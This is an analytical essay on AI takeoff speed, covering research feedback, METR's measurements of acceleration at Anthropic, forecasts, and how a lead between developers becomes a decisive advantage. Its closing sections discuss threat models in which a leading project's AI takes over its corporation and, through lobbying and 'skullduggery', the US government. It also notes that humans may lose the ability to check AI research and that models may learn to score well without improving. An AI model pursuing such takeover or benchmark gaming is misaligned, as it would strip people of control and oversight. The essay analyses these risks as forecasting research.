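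Continuity also doesn't settle how many comparable systems there will be. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that sorts several writers' views, uses "discontinuity" only for the case in which one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. It lists Christiano as expecting neither such a jump nor a decisive strategic advantage for one project. Kokotajlo, in at least some of his scenarios, expects a decisive advantage without a jump. Both views include large changes to the world, followed by an intelligence explosion, in which AI drives its own improvement. They differ on whether one project can turn a small lead into a large one.

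The date at which powerful AI arrives is a separate matter from the speed of the transition afterwards. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from the evaluation group METR, presents a small forecasting model that covers the time until an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, but not the time from there to superintelligence. Cotra thinks that many people who worry little about AI have come to expect AGI very soon, followed by a long, mild transition. She adds that the people with the shortest forecasts often have a weaker kind of AGI in mind, which makes the transition look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

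Definitions can shift forecast dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute only part of the disagreement among forecasters to differences in definition. People who share the same definitions, training and data still come to very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

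## How fast the takeoff is likely to be

Forecasters who agree on how to measure a takeoff still expect it to last anywhere from a few months to several decades. Much of their disagreement concerns *research feedback*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If the effect is strong enough, each improvement shortens the wait for the next one, but if it is weak, the boost to research fades as the remaining problems get harder. For a long time people had only analogies and economic models to argue from. In November 2026 METR published measurements from inside Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Progress there had sped up markedly, but whether it will keep speeding up is much less clear.

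### Research feedback and the number r

Suppose a company's AI does all of its research using a fixed number of chips. The research improves the company's training methods and the programs that run its models, which raises *software efficiency*, the amount of useful work the company gets from a given amount of computing. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research each month, and that research raises efficiency further. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

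The number *r* indicates which effect is stronger. Each time the total amount of research ever done (I) doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times, so efficiency is proportional to I^r.

Suppose r is 1.2. For efficiency to double, total research has to grow to 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times what it was, so each doubling takes about 1.78 times as much work as the one before. The AI workforce is now twice as productive, so it finishes that work in about 89% of the time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much work, and a workforce that is only twice as productive needs about 35% longer. If r is exactly 1, the extra work and the extra productivity cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

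The table applies this rule to a company whose first doubling takes six months, an invented figure. Ten doublings make its software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 8 days | 1 year 8 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 2 months | 3 years 2 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 7 years | 27 years |

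When r is above 1, the formula gives infinite efficiency on a finite date. No real company will get there, because r must fall as software approaches the physical limits of its chips. An r above 1 therefore implies a burst of progress but does not determine where it ends. The burst may also be fairly slow. At an r of 1.2, progress accelerates throughout, but the ten doublings still take more than three years.

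Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, have estimated r for several kinds of software, including chess programs and image recognition, and got values both above and below 1. Forethought's central estimate for AI is about 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. To estimate r, researchers have to measure research effort and software improvement, usually over a decade or so in which both rose steeply. Small changes in how they count research effort can move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other.

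### What AI cannot speed up

The calculation assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. They may not, because their experiments need chips. A company can add copies of its AI researchers up to the limit of its hardware, but adding them doesn't give it more chips for experiments.

Suppose doubling the AI workforce raises research output by only 41%, because the added researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. At an r of 1.2, the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much work as the last one. The larger workforce does that work only 1.41 times as fast, so the doubling takes 26% longer and progress slows. At this r, progress accelerates only if each doubling of the workforce raises output by more than 78%. The historical estimates of r come largely from periods when researchers and computing power grew together, so they are poor evidence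 about a workforce that multiplies while the chips stay the same.

There are good replies to this objection. More efficient software reduces the compute that many experiments need, and a researcher with better judgement needs fewer experiments. A company can also move chips from serving customers to research, though only once, and the stock of chips is growing. But all of these replies are limited by the fact that methods that work in small experiments sometimes fail in full-sized training runs, which grow along with the models. Compute is therefore likely to slow the feedback somewhat, but nobody has shown by how much.

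A more general form of the objection rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If coding takes 40% of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it runs only 1.67 times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this objection to AI 2027, a scenario with five milestones on the way to superintelligence, starting with AI that matches the best human coders on a set of research tasks. The law limits progress only while some of the work remains at human speed. The scenario's forecasters expect AI to take over that work too, so the dispute is about how soon AI can do the last and most awkward parts.

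### Arguments from before the measurements

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast AI takeoff would be. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution, in which many people invent things over decades and build on each other's inventions. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the opposing view, that AI research lacks some crucial insight, and that once someone finds it, AI will go from far below human level to human level or beyond with nothing in between.

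Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. That version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better version would bring. Whoever then built the better version would have only a small advantage over everyone else.

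Events have supported the first half of this argument. Developers have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and no single insight has taken AI from useless to superhuman. The evidence for the second half is weaker. Capable coding agents have been in wide use since 2025, yet world output still grows by only a few per cent a year, far below the 19% that Christiano's test of a gradual takeoff requires. He assumed that a slightly worse AI would have almost the same effect as a better one. That assumption can fail if firms are slow to adopt each version, or if a system is of limited use until it can do a whole job.

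Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures AI development in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms. It estimates how much more effective compute a developer needs to get from Davidson's 20% threshold to full automation, and how fast effective compute would grow. For example, if the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing the gap takes four years. If AI's own help raises growth to a hundredfold a year after the first two years, the rest takes one year instead of two, for a total of three years.

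Davidson's central estimate was also about three years. His framework, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, assumes that ability rises continuously with more computing power and better algorithms. It still allows for takeoffs shorter than a year. But in 2023 Davidson had to guess both the size of the gap and how much AI would help.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

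The 2026 measurements depend on a scoring method that remains useful as models improve. A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability, because weak models get almost every question wrong and strong ones get almost every question right. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical procedure estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

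The unit is arbitrary, as with degrees of temperature, so a model at 150 is not twice as capable as one at 75. The index is more useful for comparing gains per year, if a point represents about the same amount of progress at every level. The scores also have wide margins of error. In the table with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 154 points, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that interval equals nearly half a year's progress at the rate typical before late 2025, about 15 points a year.

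The frontier had accelerated once before. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. It links this to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to laboratories' heavier use of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards success. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, using one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest performed best across the three measures that showed an acceleration. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

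As with that earlier change, a new method can move progress from one steady rate to a higher one without AI doing any of the research. Strong research feedback would instead make the rate keep rising, but the two patterns look alike for the first year, so later changes could be misread.

Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the index. In the figures it released for Mythos Preview in April 2026, the size of the acceleration depends heavily on when it is assumed to have started. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives both of Anthropic's calculations. If the faster trend started with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it started one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or more than four times. The larger figure covers only two months, so a single unusually good model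 could produce almost any slope.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff had much more information and spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes at length, lists scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic improvements, figures on training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

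The central result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR describes this as roughly two years of historical progress in one year. From all the evidence, METR's researchers judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

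Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The drop to 1.4 may mean that the rest of the industry has accelerated less than Anthropic, but METR's data would not have included the other laboratories' best unreleased models.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer Anthropic models that the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, which finished training between July and October. Including them makes the estimate more current. But it also places them on the chart months earlier than their release dates would, so the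 comparison is fair only if METR also dated the older models by when their training ended.

METR cautioned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal growth look like acceleration. But METR also thought its estimate could prove too low for the period ahead if AI takes over more kinds of research work.

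Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

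The redactions weaken the report as public evidence, but they give little reason to suspect that its result is inflated. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had some motive to look fast. It also had a motive to look safe, and METR concluded that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research had predicted a speedup this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. The most reasonable conclusion is that Anthropic really did accelerate, to between one and a third and three times its earlier pace, though the cause is harder to establish.

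### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speedup, tentatively about 80%, to AI's help with research, but thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help it would be progressing at nearly 1.2 times the old rate. This estimate is rough because the causes may multiply each other's effects.

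Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's output is not the company's progress. Amdahl's law explains how individuals could gain that much while the company gains far less. If AI made 55% of the research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would progress twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would progress only 2.2 times as fast, so any large further acceleration would require AI to take on work that people still do.

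An earlier estimate from Anthropic is hard to reconcile with METR's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's calculation that AI would double overall progress in this way only if its effect on productivity were about ten times what Anthropic then observed. The productivity multiplier that staff report has since risen only threefold, from 4 to 12. Either the company underestimated the effect of staff productivity on overall progress, or AI has caused less of the doubling than METR supposes. Staff may also have overestimated their productivity at both dates, by different amounts.

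Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own. The r in the earlier calculation describes a company where AI does all the research, so a twofold speedup with people still in charge doesn't show whether r is above or below 1, though it is evidence that AI is useful for research.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks that automating research tasks will lead to much less than people expect. He was responding to another figure from Anthropic, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They still need their engineers, they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. He expects the same in research.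 People will give AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but they will still do the work that connects those tasks, because it is hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who all use similar models will have similar ideas, so the field as a whole won't become more productive even though individuals do.

Narayanan's best evidence is the comparison with software companies, because it concerns what happened after AI took over a task, which forecasters can only guess at. But the comparison applies imperfectly to AI research, because a software company has to find out what its customers want and wait for them to learn to use its products, while an AI laboratory can improve its own training methods without doing either. METR's figures also come from models that Anthropic has trained, so they already include any delay from the work that people still do. If that work cancelled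 all the gains from automation, the scores should not have accelerated. Narayanan could still be right about what comes next, since the connecting work will take up a growing share of the time as AI speeds up everything else.

METR looked for obstacles of this sort and found no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. According to thezvi, the analysis is among the parts Anthropic redacted. METR's researchers said they were not confident in their view of the obstacles, which had changed several times as METR received more detailed information.

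### The forecasts of late 2026

Several prominent forecasters shortened their estimates within weeks of METR's report. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 plausible.

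Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that AI abilities will probably grow much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes Patel's report that Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year" if nobody slows down.

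The AI Futures Project also updated its forecast, and its median date for what it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is now July 2027. This reverses a change it made less than a year earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had forecast fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group expected less speedup from AI before full automation. METR set out to measure that speedup, so the group had a specific reason to change its mind again. Still, such large movements in both directions suggest that the model's output depends heavily on a few uncertain inputs.

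These forecasts rely largely on METR's report, so they do not independently confirm one another. The forecasters could not see the report's most informative evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi), Mowshowitz thinks the changes go in the right direction but that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does. He also points out that in exponential forecasts, a small error in the rate of acceleration produces a large error in the date.

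Patel and Christiano both reason from AI's progress in mathematics, where it went within a few years from failing at arithmetic to solving problems that had resisted experts for decades. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of study. Patel replies that AI laboratories hardly need these abilities, because they care whether a new recipe trains a better model, and very persistently trying combinations of known ideas may be enough.

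The comparison is imperfect because, as Christiano himself mentioned, machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing. A program can verify a proof quickly and with little computing. A laboratory has to train a large model to find out whether a training method works at full size, and then put the model to work to find out whether it is more useful. AI has advanced fastest on tasks where its attempts can be checked quickly and reliably, and only some of AI research consists of such tasks.

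Heavy use of coding agents does not settle how fast the takeoff will be. Patel cites OpenAI's figures, in which the heaviest tenth of users among its researchers went from about $1,000 worth of agent use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. These figures measure an input to research, not the resulting progress. Researchers might use seven times as much AI because it has become far more helpful, or because it has become worth trying on jobs where it contributes little.

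### How one assumption moves the date

In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin, a writer on the forum LessWrong, adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate what AI can test quickly from what it cannot (ronbodkin, 2026). He divides research into three steps. AI first runs small experiments and selects the best result. Somebody then tries that result at full scale, where only part of the gain survives, and Bodkin calls this part *transfer*. Finally, only part of the gain measured at full scale is worth anything in real use, and he calls this part *validity*.

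Suppose a new method improves a small model's benchmark score by 10%, 60% of that gain transfers to large models, and 50% of what transfers is valid, meaning that it reflects real improvement. The real gain is then 3%. If AI became so good at predicting what works at scale that transfer reached 100%, the real gain would rise to 5%. Raising it further would require higher validity or better experiments. A laboratory that optimises only what it can measure may then make larger and larger gains on benchmarks, with a smaller share of them reflecting the improvement it wanted.

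Good researchers have judgement about both steps, called *research taste*. Judgement about transfer is easier to learn, because each full-sized run shows whether the prediction was right. Validity is harder to judge because evidence from real use arrives slowly, and an AI model may have learned to score well without being better. In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. That is roughly the gap between the average researcher and the best in 700. Bodkin keeps that rate for transfer but lowers it to half a standard deviation for validity.

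With both at 3, his model puts TED-AI in June 2027, a month before the AI Futures Project's own median. Lowering only validity, to 0.5, delays the date by 20 months, to February 2029. The difference compounds because research with poor judgement produces weaker AI, which then does the next round of research. The model counts years of progress at the 2025 pace, so if research ran twice as fast, validity would improve by six standard deviations in a calendar year under the faster assumption and by one under the slower.

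Bodkin gives reasons for a low figure but no measurement of it. A new benchmark, TasteVal, comes closest to providing one. According to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), it gives AI systems eight tasks from real AI development and compares their results with those of 24 human experts. AI's score for taste in experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks self-improving AI is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, partly because of these results.

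TasteVal tests whether AI can design and interpret experiments. It doesn't test the choice of problem, and its tasks have scorable results, so it is better evidence about transfer than about validity. It gives Bodkin's critics a reason to expect rapid improvement in transfer but doesn't undermine his slower figure for validity. Even with that figure, AI outperforms top experts in his model little more than two years after he wrote. This is partly because he assumes that the supply of compute grows by about 180% a year, or nearly threefold, whatever happens to the economy.

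### Gradual at first, then sudden

TED-AI would arrive about two years after the coding agents of mid-2025 on the faster version of Bodkin's model, and more than three and a half years after them on the slower. Both takeoffs last years, so they are gradual by overall length, even if people lose the ability to check or correct AI only when TED-AI arrives. But research feedback spreads progress unevenly over those years. In the earlier table, a company with an r of 2 needs 20 months for ten doublings of efficiency and makes the last five within three months. With an r of 1.2, the last five take a little over a year.

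A takeoff can therefore be gradual for years and sudden at the end. This would also explain how Christiano could argue for a gradual takeoff in 2018 and now see a serious risk of superintelligence within a year. He never denied that progress would eventually become very fast. But he expected weaker AI to transform the world first, and if superintelligence came in 2027, the economy would have changed much less by then than he predicted.

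The evidence is stronger for the gradual part of this sequence than for the sudden end. AI has improved in a long series of steps, and at Anthropic the steps now come closer together, probably with AI's help. For the takeoff to finish in a last stretch of months, AI must also take over the parts of research that people find hardest to specify and check, and a shortage of chips must not slow progress first. Neither condition has been met yet. If Narayanan is right, people will keep doing some of that work and there will be no sudden end.

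People could also decide to keep doing AI research themselves. Bodkin's model has an option in which researchers must understand the work and answer for it, which takes up their time. Without such a requirement, people may become unable to follow the research. Christiano told BetaKit that large parts of AI development would soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, and that they would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. People could then lose the ability to check the most capable systems before the fastest progress began.

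Faster progress also makes each safety test less useful. If testers need three months to examine a model thoroughly, then at the old pace the developer's newest system is three months of progress ahead of the tested one when they finish. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, the gap is about six months of progress, measured at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, it would be two and a half years, about the gap between the first ChatGPT and the coding agents of 2025.

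## How a developer's lag compares with the length of the takeoff

If a rival developer reaches each level of ability four months after the leader, it is always behind by the leader's last four months of progress, which may be a little or a lot.

Alexander considered only the length of the takeoff, but Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, had compared it with the gap between developers. Katja Grace (2014) summarised his argument for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. A project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of the others in ability, and a faster takeoff puts it further ahead. A follower's *lag* is the time it needs to reach an ability the leader already has. In the historical races that Bostrom looked at, lags ranged from a few months to a few years. Followers with lags like these would go through most of a decades-long takeoff alongside the leader,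 but they would miss a takeoff that lasted days.

Suppose five developers have lags of 0, 2, 4, 7 and 12 months. If the leader takes 48 months to get from the first useful AI to AI that people cannot model, all five have useful systems by the end of that interval, and the last has had one for three years. If the leader takes three months, only two developers have useful systems by then, and the second has had its system for one month. If the leader takes one month, no other developer has a useful system by then.

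Short lags also have a drawback, because a leader that is two months ahead can spend at most two months on extra tests before the next developer catches up. Dr. Good faces this problem in Alexander's story. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom raised the concern that openness could shorten leads in this way.

### From a lag to a capability gap

Counting the developers who arrive in time overstates the number of comparable systems, because a useful system can still be far too weak to restrain the leader's. To find out how much weaker it is, we need a measure of capability that can meaningfully double, such as the amount of research a system does in a month. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are unsuitable because the ratio of two scores has no meaning.

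If capability grows exponentially at a rate g, it is proportional to e^(gt) at time t. A follower with a lag of L has the capability that the leader had at time t − L, so the leader is e^(gL) times as capable throughout. With a lag of four months, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

Bostrom's rule follows from this formula if every takeoff involves the same total improvement. Suppose, as an invented figure, that capability has to grow 10,000-fold during the interval, however long it lasts. At the end of an interval of length T, the leader is then 10,000^(L/T) times as capable as a follower, so the gap depends only on the lag as a fraction of the interval. For the five developers, the leader's advantage at the end is:

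| Follower's lag | Interval of 48 months | Interval of 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 460 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | Follower has no useful system yet |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | Follower has no useful system yet |
| 12 months | 10 times | Follower has no useful system yet |

Five developers have useful systems by the end of the longer interval, but the last one's system is only a tenth as capable as the leader's. In the shorter interval, the second developer has a useful system before the end but is too far behind the leader to catch up.

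### Accelerating progress

Research feedback could make capability grow faster than exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^b each time capability doubles, and capability approaches infinity at a date t*. At time t, the leader has t* − t left before that date, and a follower on the same path with a lag of L has t* − t + L. The leader's capability is then ((t* − t + L)/(t* − t))^(1/b) times the follower's.

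The next table gives the leader's advantage for a lag of four months. The exponential column assumes growth of 59% a year, which gives the same advantage as the b = 1 column two years before t*.

| Leader's time before t* | Exponential | Hyperbolic, b = 1 | Hyperbolic, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.17 times | 1.17 times | 1.36 times |
| 4 months | 1.17 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 1.17 times | 5 times | 25 times |

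The follower is four months behind the leader in every row, yet with b = 1 it falls from near equality to a fifth of the leader's capability. Someone who compared the two developers only at the start could not tell which of the first two columns described them.

For a company where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, b equals 1 − 1/r, so the last column corresponds to r = 2. The gaps in that column are larger, even though the feedback is weaker, because a company with weaker feedback must already be growing faster to reach t* on the same day.

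Bostrom gave an example, which the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, of a project that takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. The project spends nine months reaching the *crossover*, the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three months on the rest. A rival six months behind is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes. The rival's lag is half the length of the takeoff, so someone comparing only the lag and the takeoff would count the rival among the developers who arrive in time, but Bostrom thought the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

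Real growth eventually meets limits, and followers can then catch up. Suppose that b is 1 and that the leader reaches a physical limit one month before t*. The leader is then five times as capable as the follower with the four-month lag. As the follower keeps improving, this advantage falls to three times after two months and twice after three, and it disappears after four. The lag therefore determines how long the leader's advantage lasts after it reaches the limit, and also contributes to the size of that advantage. This assumes that the leader does not use those four months to stop the follower.

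### When the leader doubles its pace

Suppose that two developers each gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and that one is four months behind, a gap of five points. The leader then doubles its pace to 30 points a year. If the follower doubles its pace only when it reaches the score at which the leader did, it stays four months behind, but the gap grows to ten points. If it doubles its pace on the same day as the leader, the gap stays at five points and the lag falls to two months. If it never speeds up, both the gap and the lag grow, and after a year it is 20 points behind and needs 16 months at its old pace to reach the leader's current level.

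The lag in months stays fixed if each developer's research benefits only from its own AI, whereas the capability gap stays fixed if the speedup comes from something all developers get at once, such as published methods or a model that anyone can rent. Developers use both kinds of help, so they probably fall in between. Judging by METR's figures, Anthropic's rivals may have sped up less than Anthropic has.

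Bostrom's rule depends on an unstated assumption that lags stay the same length when the takeoff is faster. If the takeoff is twice as fast but every lag is also half as long, each follower is behind by the same fraction of the takeoff as before, and the leader gains no advantage from the extra speed. A fast takeoff favours the leader only if it outpaces the spread of ideas, tools and hardware to everyone else.

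### Kokotajlo's case for dominance in a gradual takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single project might become dominant even in a gradual takeoff, contrary to what many people had concluded. He accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between about four months and three years should be worth as much as those 30 years. He put the chance that one project would get such an advantage at 30% or more.

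A project could build up this lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world. In Kokotajlo's model, each project uses all published discoveries and adds its own, which it can keep secret. The project with the most secrets has access to the most ideas, so it makes new discoveries fastest. He doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. A leader could also keep its best work off the market, since investors already supported AI companies that went years without a profit.

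Kokotajlo's own numbers support his argument less than he thought. In his scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months partway through the takeoff, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. His historical comparison requires 30 years, which six months would equal only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

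Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a more basic mistake, which was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart. Two projects that keep all their discoveries secret behave like these cars. But suppose the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public research. He compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks sharply. Holding a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

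A reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, which doesn't shrink when progress speeds up. Kokotajlo replied "Maybe." Even if the reader was right, Kokotajlo's argument would still have a gap. A project one year ahead before the speedup has one year's worth of ideas that its rivals lack. His historical comparison implies that it needs thirty years' worth, and faster progress for everyone doesn't widen its lead.

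Kokotajlo still believed that leads of a few months to three years were common, and that they would be decisive if a project could keep them. He also thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. Over three years at ten times the old pace, the world would make thirty years' worth of progress. A corporation that made 30% of it and kept everything secret would end up with nine years' worth that nobody else had, or ninety years' worth at a hundred times the old pace. This rough calculation supports his claim only towards the fast end of his range, and only if rivals don't rediscover the same things.

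The two cars in his analogy are identical, but real developers differ in how good they are at research, and small differences compound. Suppose two developers start equally capable, and one doubles its capability every five months and the other every six. When the leader has improved 10,000-fold, it is about 4.6 times as capable as its rival. If both were ten times slower, the takeoff would last ten times as long, but the gap at the end would be the same. On this argument, a slow takeoff does not protect against dominance, and many comparable systems will persist only if research feedback stays too weak for capability to multiply that far. The argument assumes that one developer stays better at research for years while its rivals fail to copy its methods or hire its staff.

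### What gap is decisive

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) calls the expectation that the first developer will dominate the "dominance doctrine". People who hold it often picture a level of AI that defeats everything below it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions this by numbering the levels of AI capability. A state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, no fixed level guarantees dominance, and the winner has to be many levels ahead.

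No ratio of capabilities is decisive by itself, because an AI that does ten times as much research as its rival is not ten times as good at stopping a missile. A more useful test is whether the leader can stop its rivals' AI projects, and prevent or survive their retaliation, in the months before they match its current abilities. That depends on particular weapons and defences as much as on AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to an argument, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. A better AI does not immediately produce these weapons, especially if robotics improves slowly. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail* gives the opposing case, in which robot factories multiply rapidly and build billions of drones, and militaries without superintelligence become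 hopelessly outclassed within years.

Robot factories would give the leader an overwhelming advantage over a country that never gets superintelligence, but a much smaller one over a close rival. A rival four months behind starts its own factories four months later. If the number of factories doubles every six months, the leader has only about 1.6 times as many. To have a hundred times as many, it would need a lead of more than three years. This assumes the rival has similar access to land, energy and materials, and that the leader doesn't attack the rival's factories while there are still only a few.

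Nuclear weapons also protect a follower, because even a small force that survives a first strike can do unacceptable damage. To overcome this deterrent, the leader would need to find the follower's submarines and launchers, or intercept its missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI could make such weapons much easier to find, and that even the impression of this ability could undermine deterrence. Nobody knows how large an AI lead this would require. A state that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres beforehand, so even an obvious lead may not last long enough to become decisive.

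Nuclear weapons help less if the leader gains power without a war. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major nation might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", probably after its own AI had taken over the corporation. The corporation would then control the country's weapons. A lead in persuasion or political strategy might be enough for such a takeover, even if the leader had no advantage in making drones.

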